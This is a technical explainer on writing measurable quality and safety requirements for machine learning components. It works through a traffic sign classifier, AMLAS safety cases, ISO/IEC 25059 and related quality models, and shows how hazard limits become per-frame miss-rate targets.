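# Quality Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Safety-Relevant Software

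## What a machine learning component is and how it differs from programmed code

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer fits a mathematical function to examples, instead of a person writing the rules that connect an input with the right output. Engineers use it where they cannot write such rules well, for instance to find pedestrians in a camera picture or a tumour in a scan. One training run produces a trained model, which consists of a fixed set of learned numbers, called parameters, and the structure that uses them. In a product, the model always works with ordinary code that prepares its input, for instance by cropping and scaling a picture, and converts its output into a form the rest of the system can use. The machine learning component is the model plus this surrounding code. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026)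 defines the component's boundary in much the same way.

If a component's failure can hurt someone, somebody has to specify beforehand how good the component must be. A quality requirement names an entity (the thing under assessment, such as a dataset or a trained model), a property of that entity, a measure and an acceptance limit. "The software shall recognise stop signs reliably" is not enough because it gives no measure or acceptance limit. *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems* (Siebert, Joeckel et al., 2021) gives an example from an office system at Fujitsu, where a model that fills in missing values counts as correct if its average relative error is at most 5%.

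### One classifier, from video to output

A traffic sign classifier is a small enough example to follow from start to finish. The raw data is about ten hours of video that researchers in Bochum recorded in 2010 while driving around Germany in daylight. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes how people marked the signs in the video and labelled each one with a class, such as "stop" or "speed limit 60". This produced 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs.

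The team then discarded most of the images, because a car slowly approaching a stop sign may film it 250 times, and near-identical pictures add little. They kept thirty evenly spaced images of each sign, and dropped signs with fewer than thirty images and classes with fewer than nine signs. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes. Each training image has a row in a text file with its name, its size, the corners of a box around the sign and the class number, in a format described on Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page. In a safety project, the choices about what to keep belong in a separate document, the data generation log.

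Half the images were then used for basic training, a quarter for validation (comparing candidate models) and a quarter for testing. All thirty images of each sign went into the same portion. Otherwise, a model could score well on the test by matching test images to training images of the same sign.

The simplest model in the benchmark used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an old statistical method. A program scales each picture to 40 by 40 pixels and converts it into a list of 1,568 numbers that describe where edges run and in which direction. Training then computes an average list for each class and a spread that all classes share. The trained model is a file containing those averages and that spread. Given a new picture, the model returns the class that fits best.

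Three ways of describing the edges produced three candidate models. Developers are supposed to choose among candidates using the validation images and record their reasons in a model development log. The candidates got 92.34%, 93.18% and 95.68% of the test images right, and Stallkamp and colleagues used the best one as their baseline. Choosing a model by its test score does no harm when the model is only a baseline in a competition, but it would be a mistake in a product, because that score would no longer be a fair estimate of how the model performs on new images.

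In use, the component takes a picture and outputs a class number. The picture no longer comes with a label, so nothing in the output shows whether the class number is right.

A competition can manage with one held-back test set. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS for models trained on labelled examples before release, and they require three separate datasets:

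- **Development data** serve to fit the model and to choose among candidates. They include both the training and the validation portion.
- **Internal test data** serve the developers for testing a candidate they think is ready. A failure, recorded in the internal test results, sends them back to work.
- **Verification data** stay out of the developers' hands until they have declared a model fit for release. An independent test on these data produces the verification results.

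People use these terms differently, which causes trouble in practice. Siebert and colleagues, for example, count a test portion as part of the development data. Data scientists use "validation" to mean tuning, while safety engineers use it to mean checking that requirements serve their purpose. A contract should define any of these terms it uses.

### Counting errors

Suppose that developers try a stop sign detector on 1,000 camera frames, 40 of which show a stop sign. The counts are invented.

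| | Model reports a stop sign | Model reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign present (40 frames) | 36 | 4 |
| No stop sign present (960 frames) | 3 | 957 |

Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right, here 36 of 39, or 92.3%. Recall is the share of real stop signs that the model reports, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of real stop signs that the model fails to report, here 4 of 40, or 10%, so recall and miss rate always add to 100%. Medical and statistical texts call the miss rate the false negative rate.

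Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 99.3% here, but it is a poor guide because a program that always answered "no stop sign" would reach 96% on the same frames and miss every sign. Precision and recall also trade off against each other. If the developers make the detector report signs on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer signs but raise more false alarms. A requirement that sets a minimum for only one of the two can therefore be met by a model that does very badly on the other.

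### From a hazard to a safety case

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, the hazard is a car that fails to detect a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Braking hard for a sign that does not exist is also hazardous, since the driver behind may hit the car. Missing a sign in one frame is not yet a hazard, because the camera captures many frames of each sign and the decision software has several chances to react. How much harm a model error can cause therefore depends on the rest of the vehicle.

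A safety requirement states what the system, or a part of it, must do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptably low. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of the frames where one stands on the planned path within 80 metres. False detections must stay below 1% in each frame. Leaving location aside, the invented detector would fail the first requirement, with a detection rate of 90%, and meet the second, with a false alarm rate of about 0.3% (3 in 960). These limits do not refer to machine learning and would apply equally to a hand-written detector.

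GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of the work on United Nations rules for automated driving, defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a feature "is designed to operate". These conditions include road type, speed and weather, and they matter when interpreting test scores. The Bochum images were taken on German roads in daylight, in March, October and November, so no score on them supports a claim about driving at night. According to Paterson and colleagues, how to show that a description of the operational design domain is complete remains a research question.

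A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as that the object detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as verification results. They must also write down their assumptions. AMLAS, for example, assumes that the earlier safety analysis found the right requirements. If it did not, even a sound argument about the model would not show that the system is safe. Nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control have long used safety cases. The first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, also takes this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*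 (2026).

### Where it differs from programmed code

**Behaviour comes from data.** Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning is needed exactly where program logic cannot express the wanted behaviour without outside data. The data then determine behaviour that no programmer chose. For example, the Bochum LDA model easily mistook other round signs for speed limits. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute this tendency to an imbalance in the training images, a third of which showed speed limits. A random forest (many decision trees that vote, each trained on a different random sample) used the same images and did not develop the tendency. A specification that covers only inputs, outputs and the algorithm leaves most of the behaviour undefined, so it also has to state what the data must contain, in what amounts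 and from which sources.

**There is often no complete specification to judge an output against.** Testers call the source of correct answers an oracle. A payroll program can be checked against the tax table, but the oracle for a photograph is usually a label assigned by a person, and people make mistakes. Two of the errors made by the competition's winning entry came from inaccurate annotation. Siebert and colleagues note that this varies by task. The full truth is available in games and simulations and part of it in labelled datasets, while a program that groups customers by similarity has no true grouping to match. A requirement to "detect stop signs" is therefore not testable until someone has decided what counts as one, including whether to count a sign half covered in snow or a picture of a sign on an advertising board. Paterson and colleagues settle a small part of this by requiring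 the labelled box to contain the entire sign even if something hides part of it.

**Correctness is statistical.** A payroll program that gets one salary wrong has a bug, and somebody fixes it. The winning sign classifier, which combined the outputs of several neural networks (layered models with very many learned parameters), got 99.46% of 12,630 test images right. The human test subjects averaged 98.84%, but the classifier still made about 68 errors. A requirement on a model has to specify how many errors are acceptable, and over which population of cases.

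A requirement also has to specify what to count, which is easier to get wrong. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a right-of-way sign so overexposed in some frames that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. Errors cluster by sign, so a model can meet a requirement to detect signs in 95% of all pooled frames by detecting nineteen of twenty signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. If misses were spread randomly across frames, thirty in a row would almost never happen. Clustering also reduces the effective sample size. At thirty images per sign, the 12,630 test images show only 421 physical signs, about ten per class on average, which is weak evidence for a claim about stop signs in particular.

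**A small change in the input can greatly change a trained model's output.** Testers of ordinary software rely on similar inputs behaving alike: if a program handles 40 and 60 correctly and has no special rule in between, 50 is probably fine. They can't assume this of a trained model. Siebert and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer, but ordinary variation can have the same effect. As the car drove past that overexposed sign, the committee classified about half the images correctly and failed on the others. A specification can address this with a robustness requirement, which states the range of variation over which performance must hold. Paterson and colleagues list six features for their detector (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign) with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations,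 and the list doesn't include dirt on the lens. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover every small variation around a given input, though in 2025 Paterson and colleagues judged that such proofs did not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

Sculley and colleagues use the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" (CACE) to describe machine learning models. If the typical values of one input change and the model is retrained, the weights on all the other inputs may shift, because training sets them jointly. The same applies to adding or removing an input and to changing the training settings, the way developers sample data or the point at which training stops. Even correcting a fault in an input may make the output worse, because a model trained on slightly miscalibrated values has probably fitted itself to the error.

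The word "everything" is an overstatement, since many changes will have effects too small to matter. Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience with live systems and did not measure how often a small change causes a large effect. But inspecting a change is not a reliable way to tell whether it is harmful, and modular design helps less than usual. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel et al., 2020) notes that a neural network cannot simply be cut into smaller networks and reused as modules. Training also involves chance, so repeated runs give different models. Test results therefore apply to one trained model, with its data and settings, and a specification should tie them to that version. After a change, the sensible default is to repeat the whole test, whereas with programmed code a programmer might retest only the changed module and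 whatever depends on it.

Reading the code of a machine learning component does not reveal how it will behave. The published layer sizes imply about 1.5 million parameters for a single network in the winning committee, and the training times imply some 25 such networks. The code that runs them is mostly multiplication and addition, and it would look much the same if the networks sorted X-rays. A reviewer can check every line without learning how the networks classify stop signs. Inspection can verify many requirements on programmed code, but it provides no evidence of what the model will do, so that evidence has to come from tests. A specification should therefore set out early which tests, on which data, will count as acceptance.

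### What stays the same

Much of the component is ordinary software. Siebert and colleagues separate the trained model from the training algorithm, which turns data into a model, and the execution algorithm, which applies the model to new inputs. They argue that both algorithms are "classical" software whose quality existing standards can describe and measure. The same holds for the code that decodes and scales pictures. If that code swaps the red and blue channels, ordinary reviews and unit tests can catch the bug. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out.

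Existing standards can help show that a training program does what its designers intended, but not that the resulting model is good, because even a faultless program will produce a poor model if the data is poor. Bugs in training code are also harder to notice than most, since the program may finish without reporting an error and produce a model that is only a few points worse than it should be.

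A component's requirements also still come from the system it belongs to. The car needs an answer within a certain time, on a certain chip, whether a model or a hand-written rule produces it. Model developers often overlook this. In 2025 Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, or should test, in machine learning models. Accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, while latency, the time a model takes to respond, made up about 6%. In many organisations nobody passes the system's requirements on to the people who train the model, so the developers are not always to blame.

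## Choosing which parts and properties to specify

A team that writes its requirements from memory will probably emphasise accuracy, as practitioners' own answers do. It can check its list against a quality model, which is a structured list of entities, their properties and the measures for them. Siebert and colleagues published one that covers most things likely to affect a component's quality, including its data and the machines it runs on. Lewis and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, cover only what a developer can test on the component itself. Neither list starts from hazards, so a safety project has to remove items from both and add a few.

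### Five views of one system

Siebert and colleagues based their work on a system in Fujitsu's accounting centre, where a model sorts purchase requests into three categories, a task clerks used to do by hand. Misclassifying a request doesn't injure anyone, which may be why they did not include safety among their properties.

The entities to specify fall into five views. The model view covers the type of model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and the trained model. These need separate entries because a type can be wrong for a task, while a miss rate is a property of one trained model. The data view separates development data, which is a fixed batch, from runtime data, which keep arriving and changing. The system view covers the components around the model, especially any that supervise its inputs or outputs. The infrastructure view covers hardware and the training and execution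 algorithms, and the environment view covers users, society and the intended scope of use.

Each entry then follows the same chain as a quality requirement: entity, property, measure and evaluation rule, which in the simplest case is an acceptance limit. "Quality of the model" has no clear measure, because nobody knows what to count. Splitting the entity or the property until the measure is clear solves this. Fujitsu's pipeline, for example, splits into preparation and classification. One preparation step fills in missing values with a trained model whose error a developer can calculate.

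These are the main entries in the scheme, slightly simplified:

| View | Entity | Property | Example measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model type | Appropriateness for the task and the kind of data | Checklist of prerequisites |
| Model | Trained model | Correctness, on development data and again at runtime | Precision, recall |
| Model | Trained model | Robustness to noise and missing values | Loss of accuracy on noisy inputs |
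| Model | Trained model | Stability | Spread of results after training on different subsets |
| Model | Trained model | Fairness | Equal error rates across groups |
| Model | Trained model | Interpretability | Number of parameters, depth of a tree |
| Data | Development data | Representativeness | Statistical tests |
| Data | Development data | Completeness | Number of missing values |
| Data | Development data | Independence of training and test portions | Statistical tests |
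| Data | Development data | Balance between classes | Ratio of classes |
| Data | Development and runtime data | Consistency with each other | Value ranges |
| System | Output supervision | Effectiveness at catching wrong outputs | False positive and false negative rates |
| System | Scope supervision | Effectiveness at noticing a changed context | Number of out-of-scope cases |
| Infrastructure | Hardware | Suitability | Computing and storage capacity |
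| Infrastructure | Training and execution algorithms | Efficiency | Time and memory used |
| Environment | Scope | Use within the intended scope | Value ranges, novelty detection |
| Environment | Training process | Environmental impact | Energy consumption |

The properties carry over to a safety project better than the measures do. A set of road images without a single night scene has no missing values, so it would count as complete. The statistical test they suggest for independence, a two-sample t-test, compares averages. If someone had scattered the thirty near-identical pictures of one traffic sign over both portions, the averages would match nicely and the test would raise no alarm. Some properties also conflict. Real roads have far more frames without a stop sign than with one, so a dataset that represents them can't be balanced. (The section on the content of training and test data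 deals with these choices.)

### Why the more accurate candidate fails

Siebert and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two candidates, I1 and I2, for the model that fills in missing values. They measure correctness by the mean magnitude of relative error, which is the gap between the model's answer and the true value, divided by the true value and averaged over all values. They measure stability by the standard deviation across runs.

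| Property of the trained model | Target | I1 | I2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (average relative error) | At most 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Stability (standard deviation across runs) | About 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

I1 passes both rules, although its error is exactly at the limit. I2 is more accurate, so a developer who compared only errors would have chosen it, but it fails because its results vary from run to run.

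The example also shows how easily an evaluation rule can go wrong. Two people would apply "about 0" differently, and the 0.2 has no unit. If it means 0.2 percentage points of error, nearly every run of I2 would beat I1, and rejecting I2 would be silly. If it means 20 percentage points, some runs would be useless. It's also unclear what varies between runs. The general definition of stability refers to training on different subsets of the data, but the worked example refers only to "different runs". A usable rule might require the standard deviation of the average relative error to stay below 0.5 percentage points over ten training runs with different random starting values (the numbers are invented).

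Whether to specify stability depends on the project. A car maker that ships one trained model with fixed parameters can test that model directly, so how other training runs would have turned out matters less. The team at Fujitsu retrains its model whenever the model makes too many mistakes, so variation between training runs affects each new model.

The second pair of candidates, for the sorting itself, are decision trees. C1 has 20 nodes and a depth of 3, and C2 has 300 nodes and a depth of 10. C2 has the better F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall), 97% against 95%. Both meet the target of 95%, but C2 fails the interpretability rule of at most 20 nodes and a depth of at most 5. In an accounting office, it may be acceptable to lose two points for a tree that a clerk can read. For a stop sign detector, somebody would have to explain which hazard the readable tree reduces, and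 whether that reduction is larger than the increase from the extra errors.

The evidence that the scheme helps is thin. Fujitsu Laboratories, whose staff had helped to build it, asked three machine learning developers, two software developers and a project manager about 22 properties, and found that they already knew and used 77% of them. Of 34 measures, 45% were already in use, people wanted to use 28%, and 15% had run into technical or cost difficulties. Three machine learning developers and three software developers later judged 83% of six measures effective. So the entries make sense to people who do this work, but none of these case studies tested whether having the list helps a team specify a better component.

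### Which attributes a developer can test

Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a list that the people building the model could work through on their own. These are often a data science team or an outside contractor, who can't test properties that only appear once the whole system is running.

They copied 163 quality attributes onto cards, taking them from three international standards and two studies, one from the travel company Booking.com and one based on interviews and a survey of practitioners. Merging duplicates left 80 groups. Two software engineers and two data scientists then decided for each group where someone could test it:

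- **On the component.** A developer can check the attribute with nothing but the component. The team put 44 groups here.
- **On the system, while constraining the component.** The attribute belongs to the whole system, but the component has to meet some condition for the system to achieve it. This applied to 65 groups, of which 40 were also testable on the component.
- **Only on the system.** The component developer has nothing to contribute. This left 10 groups.

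Co-existence shows why the middle answer matters. In the standards, co-existence means that a product works efficiently while sharing an environment and resources with other products, without harming them. Suppose a sign detector shares a chip with the lane-keeping software. The detector's developers can't test co-existence, because they don't have the lane-keeping software and don't know what else will run on the chip. The vehicle's engineers do know, so they can allot the detector, say, 30 milliseconds per frame and 400 megabytes of memory, and the developers can test both limits. Scalability is similar. It was among the ten properties that practitioners mentioned most, but the team dropped it because it depends mainly on the infrastructure that serves the model. The component can contribute by being fast and easy to deploy in several copies.

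The four people agreed only moderately before they discussed their answers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A specifier should therefore expect disputes and settle them in a meeting with both a system engineer and a model developer.

Further merging reduced the 44 groups to 30 attributes in seven categories:

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
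| Behaviour analysis | Analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | Explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | Deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour |
| Maintenance and evolution | Domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
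| Responsible AI | Compliance, economic risk, fairness, health and safety risk, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk |
| Security and privacy | Privacy, resistance to malicious use |

The list includes only attributes that a developer can test, so it omits about 25 groups that constrain the component from outside, such as co-existence. It includes time behaviour but not the reason for a 30-millisecond limit. A developer who works from the 30 attributes alone will have to invent such limits or leave them blank.

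Lewis and colleagues define the health and safety attribute as the component's capability to mitigate risks to the health and safety of "system users", which leaves out a pedestrian in front of a car. Whether a pedestrian whom the component fails to detect gets hurt also depends on the brakes, the speed and the other sensors, so by the team's own test most of this attribute belongs to the system rather than the component. A safety project can use the attribute as a heading for requirements derived from hazards.

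The 22 practitioners in the team's 2025 survey also judged the list. They came from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial organisation. They rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as most important, and thought resistance to malicious use was the hardest to test. All 22 agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes in testing uncovers more problems before production.

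That agreement is weak evidence, because the statement is easy to agree with and more than half of the respondents had no experience with quality attributes beyond reading about them. Nobody compared the faults found by teams with and without the list. Ratings for health and safety risk were mixed, which may only mean that few respondents build things that can injure someone. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and plan a larger evaluation. Their open-source testing tool, MLTE, has at least one example test for each attribute, which is probably more useful to developers for now than the ratings.

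### The ISO standards and their current editions

Both groups refer to ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software product quality. Its 2023 edition has nine characteristics, among them functional suitability, reliability, maintainability and safety, each with several sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts this model to AI systems. It adds robustness, transparency, functional adaptability (the ability to learn from new data or from earlier results) and two kinds of human control. It also changes functional correctness, which has to allow for an expected error rate according to the draft by ISO (2022).

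The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is the one to cite at present. ISO (2023) lists it as published in June 2023 and due for revision, and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) is the same text as a European standard. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), voting on a draft second edition ran from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In June 2026 ISO still listed that edition as under development, while arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page on a website for software architects, refers to a final draft. Publication may be close, so a contract should specify which edition applies.

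The first edition's product quality model, which builds on the 2011 version of ISO/IEC 25010, has no safety characteristic. Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) noticed this gap and added safety to their own extended model in *Navigating the EU AI Act*. The draft second edition includes safety, with five sub-characteristics: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration.

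Researchers have often criticized the standard. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers, and the largest group, 13, dealt with shortcomings of existing quality models. The complaints about ISO/IEC 25059 included too few AI-specific attributes and a lack of metrics, thresholds and test methods. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) also calls the standard too high-level for industry to apply without further work.

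Part of this criticism is unfair. ISO has a companion document of measures, ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024, which it is also revising. No general standard could sensibly set the thresholds, because a tolerable miss rate for stop signs depends on the vehicle. But some definitions are unusable as requirements. The draft second edition defines robustness as maintaining functional correctness "under any circumstances", which no test can show. Lewis and colleagues write "under specified fault modes or conditions", which a specifier can turn into a list of rain, glare and dirt levels.

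### System and component attributes in one list

Lewis and colleagues object to ISO/IEC 25059 mainly because it mixes attributes of the system with attributes of the component. The standard does list co-existence and installability in the same table as functional correctness, without indicating which ones a model developer can test. It's harder to call this a mistake, since the standard covers AI systems and co-existence is a valid attribute of a system. The mixing becomes a problem when a buyer attaches the whole table to a contract for a component. The supplier must then promise things it can't check, and in practice it will probably ignore them.

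Kelly and colleagues see an advantage in broad attributes because those that apply at several levels are easier to match to the broad requirements of the EU AI Act. They keep the mixed list and divide the work afterwards with design contracts, in which each company in a supply chain states what it guarantees and what it assumes from the others. In their traffic sign example, the provider of the finished product can guarantee explainability only by assuming that someone can analyse the recognition component and understand its behaviour. That assumption then becomes a technical requirement for another company. The mixed list does no harm if somebody divides the work this way, but buyers who skip this step are better off starting with the component list.

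### Where data quality belongs

In *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems*, Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab (2025) include data quality in their model. They counted the attributes named in 37 papers, kept those with more than four mentions and merged related ones, which left 11. Data quality had 13 mentions, and data quantity, which they treat as part of it, had 6. Kelly and colleagues also include data quality, because the safety of an AI system depends heavily on its data. Lewis and colleagues agree that it is very important but want a separate model for it, which they have not yet developed. ISO also covers data quality in separate standards, with ISO/IEC 25012 for data quality in general and the ISO/IEC 5259 series extending it to AI.

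There is a reasonable case for separating data requirements from component requirements, because training data are not part of the delivered component, different people look after them, and a buyer can test a component without seeing them. But a safety case needs evidence about the data, because a test score on unsuitable data cannot support a safety claim. Siebert and colleagues treat a dataset as an entity with its own properties, alongside the trained model, which seems the best arrangement for a specification. Whichever list a team uses, it should check that data requirements appear somewhere and have an owner, since the 30 attributes alone include none.

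Safety and fairness were the most frequently named attributes, with 19 papers each, but Indykov and colleagues placed safety under reliability when they merged attributes. For safety-relevant software, this is a more serious weakness in their counting method than the place of data quality. A component that always meets its specification is reliable, but it can still be dangerous if the specification is wrong. Frequency is also a poor guide to what a particular system needs. One of the six experts who reviewed the model said it lacked compatibility, which only two papers had named.

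### One index or many limits

Siebert and colleagues allow a team to weight each property and add the weighted scores up through the hierarchy into a single index. Such indexes are a common way to present software quality to managers. They force people to state how much each property matters to them, and they make candidates easy to rank.

An index that averages scores is dangerous as an acceptance rule for a safety-relevant component. Suppose a detector is scored out of 100 on five equally weighted properties and needs an average of 80. It scores 100 for speed, memory use, documentation and false alarms, but 0 for its miss rate on partly hidden signs. Its average is exactly 80, so it passes. Giving the miss rate more weight makes a poor result harder to offset, but doesn't prevent it from being offset. The worked example by Siebert and colleagues avoids this problem because it sets rules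 only at the lowest level and applies each one separately. A safety project should do the same and reject any candidate that breaks a single safety limit. An index can then help to choose among the remaining candidates.

### Cutting the list to what the hazards need

The two quality models and the standard together contain far more properties than a project can specify well. Working in the following order keeps the project's list short and leaves a record of why each property is on it.

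1. **Write down the hazards.** For the stop sign detector they are the missed sign and the needless braking. If nobody has done the system's safety analysis yet, the list has to wait for it.
2. **List the entities that exist in this project**, using the five views. A model bought from a supplier brings in somebody else's training data. Without a runtime monitor, there is no output supervision to specify.
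3. **Connect each property to a hazard in one sentence.** The sentence explains how a bad value could cause the hazard or hide it from the testers. Dependence between training and test data never makes a car miss a sign, but it can make a bad detector look good. If nobody can write a plausible sentence, the property moves to the ordinary quality list.
4. **Decide where someone can test it.** System engineers turn attributes like co-existence into limits for the component. Attributes that only the system can show go back to the system team, with a named owner.
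5. **Write the measure, the conditions and who will supply the limit.** If no measure comes to mind, the property is still too broad and needs splitting.
6. **Compare the result with ISO/IEC 25059 and the 30 attributes**, and record a reason for every omission. The standard's own scope statement mentions this use, as a check on completeness. Doing it last stops the team from copying the standard's list and inventing the hazards to fit.

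For the stop sign detector, some of the decisions might look like this:

| Property | Connection to a hazard | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | The car does not stop | Keep, test on the component |
| False detection rate | The car brakes without cause | Keep, test on the component |
| Robustness to rain and glare | Misses cluster in bad weather | Keep, with stated levels |
| Time behaviour | The detection comes too late to brake | Keep, with a limit from the vehicle's engineers |
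| Co-existence | Other software delays the detector | Replace with time and memory limits |
| Representativeness of the development data | The model has never seen certain signs | Keep, as a data requirement |
| Independence of training and test data | Test scores hide a high miss rate | Keep, as a data requirement |
| Functional adaptability | A model that keeps learning may get worse after its tests | Forbid learning in operation |
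| Explainability | None, unless the safety case relies on explanations | Move to the ordinary list |
| Reusability | None | Move to the ordinary list |

How a property should be classified depends on the project. Fairness has little relevance to detecting stop signs, but a pedestrian detector that misses children more often than adults has both a fairness problem and a safety problem. The difference in miss rates therefore belongs among the safety requirements, with its own limit.

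If the final list contains only properties the developers were already measuring, the hazards probably did not influence the selection. A list of forty properties, most of them without a limit, suggests that someone copied a standard without narrowing it down.

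## Turning system hazards into measurable model requirements

The list for the stop sign detector now has entries such as "miss rate: keep", but no numbers. Deriving those numbers from the hazards is probably the least developed part of the work. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveyed the literature and found few attempts to derive a model's requirements systematically from those of its system. AMLAS requires this step but gives no detailed method.

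The most useful public example again concerns stop signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), takes the detector from Paterson and colleagues and applies a specification for AI in road vehicles to it. The result is three safety requirements (SR), which would suit any technology, and two machine learning requirements (MLR) for the model's developers:

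| Label | Requirement, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, keep false detections below 1% per frame |
| SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
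| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 over listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |

They look precise enough to copy into a contract, but a detector can meet several of them and still be dangerous.

### From missed signs to frames

The derivation starts with how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles under its safety analysis. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing this limit with what a careful and competent human driver achieves. Dividing the limit by the number of stop signs the car meets in that distance gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The system architect then uses the frame rate and the decision software to work out how many detections the car needs per sign. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine how early it needs them.

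Hawkins gives the method and the final 95%, but none of the numbers in between, so nobody can check whether the 95% follows. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

1. The safety analysis tolerates one missed sign in 10,000 miles, or 0.1 per 1,000 miles.
2. The car meets 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, so it may miss one sign in 1,000.
3. At 30 miles per hour the car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera that takes ten frames a second films the sign 60 times.
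4. Comfortable braking, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 45 metres. Only the frames from the first 35 metres, about 26 of them, come early enough.
5. The decision software brakes once ten of those 26 frames contain a detection.

The required detection rate per frame also depends on how strongly misses are correlated across frames, which isn't in the list. If misses are independent, a rate of about 67% is enough to keep missed signs to one in 1,000, so the 95% in SR1 is much stricter than necessary. If the detector finds a given sign either in every frame or in none, the rate has to be 99.9%, and the 95% in SR1 allows fifty times too many missed signs.

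Two detectors with the same 5% miss rate per frame both satisfy SR1. The one from the first section that fails to detect one sign in twenty in any frame would miss five signs every 1,000 miles here. The other's misses are independent between frames, so it would miss a sign ten frames in a row only about once in 10^13 attempts.

SR1 also gives late frames the same weight as early ones. A car that queues at the junction for 30 seconds adds 300 close-up frames to the 60 from its approach. Under SR1, the detector may then miss 18 of the 360 frames. If it misses the first 18, only eight useful frames remain, too few for the decision software in the example.

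### Whether misses come singly or in runs

Real detectors produce both patterns. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector misses in one frame but finds in the frames immediately before and after. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) treats detection success as correlated over time because success depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. The overexposed sign in the Bochum images is an example of this second pattern.

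Runs of consecutive misses matter more for safety. *MTBF Model for AVs*, a 2022 paper by Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, reports a test of a detector for lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) on 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours of driving. In 17 frames, the detector missed objects in a way that could cause a severe crash, and these frames belonged to three events. If misses this rare were independent, they would almost never occur in consecutive frames. The paper's model treats every frame as a new situation, which gives 12 dangerous misses per hour. Counting events gives about two. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their method counts one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames each.

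*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller calculation for a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres per hour. The tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row. Simulation and physics showed that interrupting the braking for another five frames can cause a crash, so the team calculated the chance of at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. Their lidar detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames. After allowing for sampling error and crowded scenes, they estimated that one approach in 10,000 would be dangerous. They also assumed a junction every 500 metres with a stopped car at each, which gives one possible crash per 5,000 kilometres. The traffic assumptions are pessimistic, but the calculation also assumes that misses are independent.

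Salay and colleagues point out that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every frame. If the detector can't recognise one car in 1,000, those cars alone cause ten times as many dangerous approaches as the calculation predicts.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives similar targets for an aircraft system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while they taxi. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The software confirms a sign once the model detects it in at least six of 12 images. If images were independent, the model could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of them and still meet that limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

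Pai admits that successive images are not independent, but defends the formula as a way to set the target, provided that nobody uses it to verify the finished component. This is reasonable only because the component must still meet the separate limit of 2 in 10,000 on real image sequences. A model that missed one sign in ten in every image of that sign would meet the image target but exceed the limit by a factor of 500.

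The formula's result also changes little with the hazard limit. Tightening the limit a hundredfold, to 2 in a million, lowers the tolerable miss rate per image only from 12.4% to about 6%. A target that changes so little depends mainly on the independence assumption.

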